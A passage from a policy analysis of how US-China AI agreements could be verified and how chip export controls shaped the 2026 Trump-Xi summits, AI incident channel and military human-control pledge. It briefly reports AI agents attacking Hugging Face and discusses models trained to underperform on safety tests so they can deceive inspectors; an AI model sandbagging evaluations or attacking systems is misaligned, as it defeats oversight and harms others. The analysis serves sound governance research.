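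If companies started now, the new chips would become common sometime between mid-2032 and late 2034. By then, the limits proposed today may be too high, and China may depend less on foreign suppliers, which would make it harder to insist on a feature in every chip. Devices that inspectors can attach to existing chips are therefore more useful in the near term. Scher and Thiergart thought companies could design and test one version of the guarantee processor in less than two years and then add it to chips already in use.

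### Whose hardware each side would have to trust

China would have little reason to trust a security feature designed by an American company. The chip might send data to Washington as well as to the inspectors, or Washington might be able to disable it. The United States would have the same doubts about Huawei's chips. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey that found no single method of checking a chip's design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable opponent. Unlike a software flaw, a hidden flaw in the silicon can't be repaired after the chip has left the factory.

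The United States would also have to trust production counts from Chinese factories. Foreign inspectors could compare counts of processors, memory and finished chips in China as they would in Taiwan, but they would learn how many of SMIC's chips worked, which is one of its most sensitive figures. Counting only finished chips would reveal less, but it would also make missing chips harder to notice. Satellite estimates are too imprecise to replace inspections. Cottier and Bye's upper estimate for Huawei's Horinger site was about four times their lower one.

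Petrie and colleagues propose addressing distrust by publishing the whole design of the guarantee processor and letting every side monitor its production. This would expose many flaws, but each side would still have to confirm that the factory had followed the published design.

Baker and colleagues suggest using devices that both countries have inspected and that sit outside the chip. Engineers from each side could examine a power meter or a network device much more easily than a processor with 200 billion transistors. Cankaya and colleagues go further with a gateway in which each side can use its own processors. Simple optical parts split the light in the cable so that both sides see the same signal. China could confirm that only fingerprints went to the American inspectors, and the Americans could confirm that the fingerprints matched the traffic. Neither would have to trust the other's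 chips, but both would have to trust the security of the building.

| Remedy | What the two sides would still have to trust | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras on site | That inspectors will not steal secrets | Possible now |
| Security features inside chips | The designer and the factory | Basic versions on sale; treaty versions years away |
| Guarantee processor with a published design | That factories follow the design | Proposal |
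| Gateway with optical splitters | The security of the building | Specified, not built |
| Power meters | The meter and, in Kimpson's method, the first recording | Tested on single chips; only simulated for whole data centres |
| Repeating work in a shared data centre | The shared data centre | Not built |

The two countries could develop these tools together before they agreed on any limits. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) finds that verification is one of the more suitable subjects for joint research. It cites the Joint Verification Experiment, in which the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on ways to check compliance with nuclear agreements. Either side could hide a weakness in jointly built equipment, but Cankaya and colleagues' design reduces that danger because each side can check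 what the other's equipment does.

IFP reports that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people worldwide work on technical methods for verifying AI agreements. It wants an American consortium of government and industry to provide test equipment, offer prizes and build a data centre whose work outsiders could verify. It also proposes a contest in which teams sign mock agreements and win prizes for breaking them without getting caught, or for catching the others. The best test cluster might cost tens of millions of dollars. Without such tests, nobody will know whether a method that works in a laboratory can withstand a government determined to defeat it.

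### Which agreements governments could check

The table assumes that the parties let inspectors in. It combines the published estimates with the training times above, so the dates are rough.

| Agreement | What inspectors would need | When they could check it |
|---|---|---|
| A limit on building large data centres | Satellite images, power records and site visits | Now |
| A shutdown of declared AI clusters | Access to the sites and proof that the power stays off | Now |
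| A ban on runs above 10^27 FLOP | A count of chips at the largest sites, and staff inside them | Now, with very intrusive inspections; after more research, with less |
| A ban on runs above 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP while data centres keep serving users | A nearly complete chip registry and a reliable way to recognise training | After several years of research |
| A rule that only tested models may go into use | Proof that the tested model is the one in use | After more research |
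| A promise that a model has no dangerous abilities | Tests that a developer or model cannot deceive | Perhaps never |
| A limit that a few dozen chips could break | A way to find very small clusters | Perhaps never |

The first, which is the kind of agreement Wenger proposed, is the easiest to check because a new data centre takes a long time to build and uses a lot of power. Inspectors could also confirm a shutdown at declared sites without any new technology. They would be less sure that there were no undeclared sites, especially if a government had tried to hide one.

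Agreements about what a model can do are harder to check than agreements about how many chips trained it. Secure chips could show that a developer released the same model it tested, but not that the test found every dangerous ability. A developer could also train a model to do badly on the tests, and Petrie and colleagues call designing tests that still work in that case a very difficult open problem.

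Inspectors could check a shutdown or a limit on construction, so Sacks's view that the United States can't verify a slowdown is too broad. It is closer to true for the more precise agreements that most governments would prefer. IFP warns that without better tools, a plan to slow only the riskiest AI work could turn into a pause for all of it. Governments that want to keep most of AI's benefits under an agreement therefore have a strong reason to fund research on such tools before they start to negotiate.

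## What chip pressure has produced in AI safety talks

The United States and China have not yet tried to agree on any limit that inspectors would have to verify. In 2026, Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Their governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to warn each other about serious incidents. The United States kept most of its chip controls throughout the year and added a new one in November. Supporters and critics of chip pressure can both cite these meetings, so it matters what each government asked for and when.

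China also came to the meetings with a chokepoint of its own, which it had already used against the chip controls.

### China's minerals and the trade truce

In December 2024, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The ban also covered superhard materials, and China began to review graphite exports more strictly, according to VOA (2026). The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) describes the ban as retaliation for the Biden administration's widening chip controls. The US Geological Survey estimates that China accounted for 99% of the world's primary production of low-purity gallium and 36% of its mined antimony in 2025.

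China's first controls on rare earths were a response to tariffs. The October 2025 controls followed an American export rule.

| American measure | Chinese response | What became of them |
|---|---|---|
| New limits on memory and chipmaking equipment, December 2024 | Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for American buyers | China has suspended the ban until 27 January 2027; the chip limits remain |
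| Worldwide tariffs, April 2025 | Controls on seven rare earths | Washington still complained of shortages in September 2026 |
| Affiliates Rule, September 2025 | Much broader rare-earth controls, October 2025 | Both sides have suspended these until 10 January 2027 |
| Remote access rule, November 2026 | Threat of countermeasures | The rule is in force; China had not named a specific response to it by early December |

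Trump and Xi agreed to a truce in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October 2025. Each side shelved its latest escalation, and China suspended the mineral ban in November. A Bloomberg report in The Straits Times says China's export controls helped make Washington back down. The two leaders extended the truce by two months at the Washington summit, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). China also extended its suspension of the mineral ban on 24 November, five days after the remote access rule took effect.

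China's suspension left some of its export controls in place. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China still has general licensing requirements and a ban on sales to American military users. Beijing can therefore slow deliveries without formally ending the truce. In its September fact sheet, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), the White House still wanted rare-earth shipments to "return to appropriate levels".

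### Why the truce did not reach AI safety

A truce was fairly easy to agree on because both governments could hurt each other quickly, and both could get relief by ending measures they had only just introduced. Under an AI safety agreement, each government would have to restrict its own developers. Neither had done this to the other's satisfaction before the trade war, so returning to earlier conditions through a truce would not achieve it.

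A trade truce is also easy to police. Suppose a government gains 10 a month by breaking an agreement and loses 30 a month to retaliation once the other side notices. If noticing takes d months, its gain over a year is

120 − 30 × (12 − d).

Threats of retaliation that can sustain a trade truce may fail to sustain an AI agreement, because a hidden training run can take much longer to detect than a mineral ban. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government gains 10 points for each month its violation goes undetected and loses 20 for each month of retaliation after that. American importers would notice a Chinese mineral ban within about a month, so China would end the year 210 points worse off. A government that hid a forbidden training run for ten months would end the year 60 points better off. Inspectors would have to find the training run in less than eight months for retaliation to deter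 it.

The truce helped AI diplomacy indirectly by making three friendly summits possible in one year. The summits gave officials deadlines and a reason to have something to announce, and officials would probably have had neither in a trade war.

But Washington used some of its leverage for other things. In Busan it traded the Affiliates Rule for relief from the rare-earth controls. Neither side's published terms include any promise about AI safety. A future coalition that refused chips to China over safety would have to expect the same kind of retaliation, and chipmakers that need Chinese gallium and germanium would bear some of the harm.

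### Beijing, May 2026

Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May was the first by an American president since 2017, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). AI was a small part of the results. Hindustan Times' *White House fact sheet on Trump's China visit cites Iran agreement* lists new boards on trade and investment, Chinese purchases of aircraft and farm goods, and a promise to address American concerns about supplies of yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium, but does not mention AI.

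Academics saw more in the visit. According to Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, the visit helped bring AI into a more pragmatic dialogue between the two governments. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* was more cautious, describing the "uncertain promise" of the new channels for consultation. Neither the dialogue nor the channels amount to a commitment that anyone could later check.

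There was little open conflict over chips at the time. Washington had opened the way for H200 sales in January, and Beijing was discouraging its companies from buying them. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative American think tank, noted in early June that the summit had brought no new export controls or tariffs, and that both sides had prioritized the truce.

CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) judged that Beijing wanted to forestall new tariffs and export controls. If so, the threat of more chip controls gave Xi a reason to keep relations with Trump friendly. There is no sign that it made him more willing to limit Chinese AI.

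### Washington, September 2026

By September, AI had become harder to leave out of US-China talks because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and some of the leading American developers were calling for a slower pace. On 20 September the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York for 12 hours of talks, according to Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit*.

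Bessent proposed a system for the US and China to alert each other to AI incidents, and the Americans kept chip export controls out of the discussion, Stanciuc (2026) reported the next day in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. The system would cover incidents that threaten national security, according to Sedensky (2026) in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*.

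After the meeting, Bessent said the two sides had agreed on a formal dialogue and an "incident line", and would then try to agree on which dangers were most serious. *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months* reports that his examples were uncontrollable agents and attacks by non-state hackers. Qazinform adds biological weapons in the hands of non-state groups. In the same interview, Bessent blamed the Hugging Face attack on OpenAI's management, "not a bunch of agents". The proposed line would suit that kind of incident.

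The leaders confirmed the plan during Xi's state visit a few days later. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) lists a communication channel for AI incidents and an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next round in November. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Xi told Trump the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI.

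In its account, the White House wrote that the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but China's list leaves this out and still calls it AI. The difference is harmless in itself, but governments that publish separate lists can later disagree about more important terms.

The heads of Nvidia and AMD sat at the presidents' table at the state dinner, but neither government announced any change to the chip controls. The American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said his side had taken national security export controls "off the table" in the week's trade talks, according to The Korea Times. Greer, who also attended the New York meeting, said nobody raised export controls during its AI discussions. So the United States did not offer to ease the controls in return for safety commitments, and China is not known to have asked it to.

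China had taken a different position two years earlier. Former Biden administration officials told reporters that at talks on AI safety in Geneva in May 2024, Chinese officials made unwinding U.S. chip controls a condition for progress on safety. No second round took place before Biden left office. Their account is the best evidence that the controls can obstruct even modest cooperation, but it comes from one side, and the Chinese may have used the controls as an excuse.

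Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Beijing has stopped pressing the point because it has grown more confident about making its own chips. If he is right, both sides of the argument over controls have a problem, because the controls no longer stand in the way of a dialogue and an offer to lift them would gain less than it would have in 2024.

Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group offers another reason for the silence. Powerful groups in both countries oppose concessions on chips, so neither government would admit to making progress on them. He thinks Beijing probably sought private assurances that Washington would not add new controls, but the public statements can't show whether it did.

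### Shenzhen, November 2026

Shortly before the next summit, Bessent told an American audience about his plans for the dialogue. He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). These commitments are light, but advice on testing could help both governments if their experts spoke frankly.

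On 16 November, the Commerce Department issued the remote access rule, which took effect on the day Trump and Xi met. The Treasury had helped to write it, so Bessent's department was leading the AI dialogue with China while helping to tighten the chip controls. Either it expected China to keep talking despite the rule, or it considered the chip controls more important than the talks.

China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and said it went against understandings between the two sides, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted. Neither ministry's published response threatened the AI dialogue.

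Two days after these protests, Xi told Trump that their countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) also reports that they agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. China did not publicly suspend or narrow safety talks in November, although people who think chip pressure obstructs cooperation would expect it to do so after a new control.

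CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that neither Trump's opening remarks nor China's account of the meeting mentioned chips. But China's account quoted Xi as calling for disagreements to be managed constructively, which Bloomberg's report in NDTV interprets as a veiled reference to the new rule.

The summit seems to have influenced chip policy more than the reverse. CNA cites American media reports that Trump had put off tougher limits. When reporters asked about divisions in his administration over how hard to press Beijing, he replied, "I don't think you want to insult China just before you get there". He also told Fox News that the United States might sell China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once better ones were available. In CNA's account, he was talking about the chips' age and set no condition on AI safety.

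### Human control of military decisions

Back in the United States on 20 November, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the summit contains this agreement. Xi's general remark about human control is consistent with it but does not mention the military. TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* notes that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor it. The two governments would have to decide what counts as a major operation and how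 much a person must do to be involved in one.

An officer who has ten seconds to approve an AI system's list of targets is involved in the decision, but may have no real chance to reject the list. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations. He wants governments to work out realistic scenarios in which AI errors could start or escalate a war.

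In November 2024, while the chip controls were in force, Biden and Xi reached a clear but narrow understanding that covered only nuclear weapons. Weeks later, Washington tightened the controls and China responded by restricting mineral exports, but China is not known to have withdrawn from the understanding. It has so far retaliated against chip controls mainly through trade.

### Whether the incident channel works

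The channel was not yet operating in mid-November. VOA, citing Reuters, reported that contact about AI incidents still depended largely on senior officials speaking directly. Bessent said at the time that the two sides would use the Shenzhen meetings to work out how to warn each other. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced that the channel was working or published any detailed results from the AI dialogue's November round.

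Direct contact between Bessent and He is better than nothing, but an AI agent that escapes at night could spread for hours before either man heard of it. A working channel would need people on duty in both countries who know whom to call, and an agreed list of reportable incidents, since each government might prefer to keep quiet about an accident in one of its laboratories. Neither measure requires concessions on chips, so the substance of the chip dispute can't explain the delay, though the dispute may have made officials less willing to confide in each other.

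Guo Shan of Hutong Research, a consultancy, told CNA that the chances of AI safety talks had probably narrowed since the scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China. She thinks the scandal exposed a fight inside the American government, and that Chinese officials "don't really know who they can talk to".

| Summit | Result on AI | Chips at the time | Public link between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
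| Beijing, May | Better prospects for a dialogue, no specific commitment | H200 sales allowed under licence; no new controls announced | None reported |
| Washington, September | Regular AI dialogue; incident channel agreed | Most controls unchanged; Washington kept them off the table | None |
| Shenzhen, November | Calls for more coordination; human involvement in military decisions, according to Bessent | Remote access rule took effect that day | None; China threatened countermeasures without mentioning the AI dialogue |

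### The G20 and the January deadline

The leaders' next chance to meet is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump told Fox News that Xi would attend, the Russian outlet AiF reported in *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). But on 4 December he said only that China would be represented in some way, according to the Greek news site MyPortal. *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), from a German investment site, lists AI regulation among the expected subjects, along with trade and Taiwan. It relies on other outlets' reporting, and neither government appears to have published an agenda.

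Relations have become tenser since Shenzhen. On 30 November, China announced export controls on certain advanced robots and their components, which will apply from 29 December. The German article cites Reuters as saying restrictions on selected AI and biotechnology products will follow. Within hours of China's announcement, Washington warned American companies about the risks of doing business in China. It had announced plans for 20% tariffs on Chinese goods a few days earlier, and said it could double them if trade talks collapsed, according to The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms*.

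China's commerce ministry answered on 1 December with a list of grievances. They included the remote access rule and Treasury sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups accused of stealing trade secrets, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’* (2026). The ministry still asked for a "constructive and stable" relationship.

If the truce lapses on 10 January, China could bring back its October 2025 rare-earth controls and an additional 24% tariff on American goods. By then, Democrats will have taken control of both chambers of Congress after winning them in November. William Yang of the International Crisis Group told NDTV that Democrats intend to press for strict controls on advanced AI chips. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit told CNA that the MATCH Act would probably be "a pretty big red line" for China.

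That bill could be a better test than the remote access rule was, because a law would be harder for Trump to soften and this one would affect the chipmaking machines China needs to replace foreign chips. If Congress passed it and China responded only by restricting minerals, the AI dialogue would look fairly safe from the chip dispute. If China cancelled the next round of talks, critics of the controls would have the evidence they have lacked in 2026.

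### The wider forums

Other governments have been discussing AI safety in forums where chips are rarely used as leverage. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with the first scheduled for Geneva in July 2026. The panel summarises research and does not recommend policies. The General Assembly limited both to civilian AI, so their mandates exclude Bessent's understanding on military decisions and the military uses of AI that Washington cites to justify its chip controls.

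The UN bodies, like China in its own proposals, treat computing power mostly as something poorer countries lack. UN talks could lead to shared data centres or cheaper access to them, but the UN is a poor place to negotiate over American export licences because Washington does not want it to regulate AI. The United States voted against the panel's membership in February 2026. Trump told the leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, on the same day Xi called for closer coordination with the United States.

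The AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in Britain have brought the United States and China together more often. Both signed the Bletchley declaration in November 2023, a year after the first chip controls. In Paris in February 2025, China signed the final statement and the United States refused, which is hard to explain by chip pressure on China. The New Delhi summit of February 2026 dealt mainly with spreading the benefits of AI. India joined Pax Silica during that summit, but it signed separately, and its membership did not depend on any safety promise it made there.

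The nine countries that signed the Paris safety declaration in November 2026 went further on testing and incident reports, again without making chip supplies depend on these commitments. They did not need the consent of Washington or Beijing, which may be why their promises were more specific.

National AI institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, have had an international network since November 2024. Its founding members include the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the European Union, but not China. The institutes compare testing methods and have run joint tests. They don't track chips or decide who may buy them. The American institute and the bureau that licenses chip exports both belong to the Commerce Department, so the US government could make the institute's tests a condition of a licence without creating a new agency, but there is no sign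 that it has done so.

The G20 is unlikely to fill the gap. Patrick (2026) reported in July, in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, that the United States had removed much of the substance from the summit's agenda and saw it mainly as a setting for Trump and Xi to meet.

### Pressure, incidents or trade

Supporters of chip pressure can argue that it brought China into talks. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told NDTV that China "needs to stop this spiral of additional export controls", and that Trump is its best hope of doing so. An AI dialogue lets China please him while giving up almost nothing, which may well partly explain its friendliness in 2026.

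Chip pressure is a weaker explanation for the content of the agreements. Washington proposed the incident system, so the United States was the one seeking something from China on AI safety in September. It did not offer to relax the controls in return, and Greer's account suggests that it did not threaten to tighten them either. China agreed to talk and to share warnings, but accepted no limit on its developers. If the controls gave Washington leverage over Chinese AI policy, Washington has either not used it or gained very little from it.

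AI incidents explain the timing and subject of the September summit's agreement better than chip pressure does. The main chip controls hardly changed between the May and September summits, while accusations that Chinese companies had stolen American AI became more frequent. Yet the May summit produced no specific commitment on AI, and the September summit produced a dialogue and an incident channel. Bessent's examples of the dangers that the dialogue and channel should cover included the uncontrollable agents that had just caused trouble in the United States.

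Trade interests explain why the leaders were meeting. ABC News reports that the September summit produced no major breakthroughs. It quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw an effort to make the new stability between the two countries more durable. An incident channel fits that purpose, because an unexplained cyberattack could have ended the truce. Officials who wanted to protect the truce would have had reason to set up a channel even if they thought AI risk was modest.

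China linked AI safety to chip controls in Geneva in 2024 but not in New York in 2026. It is hard to draw conclusions from this difference because several things changed between the meetings. The United States had a different president, Chinese chipmakers supplied far more of their home market, AI systems had become more dangerous, and both governments had learned how much a trade war could hurt them. Any one of these could explain the change, and there is only one pair of meetings to compare. No one can observe how the talks would have gone without the controls. China might have agreed to an incident channel years earlier, or it might have seen no reason to agree to one.

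The US and Chinese governments' public statements leave out whatever they said in private about chips, and every agreement they have reached commits them to little. China's willingness to set up a hotline during a chip dispute does not show that it would accept a cap on AI training during one. Supporters of chip pressure have no better evidence that it would win safety commitments, since Washington has never publicly offered China chips in return for one.
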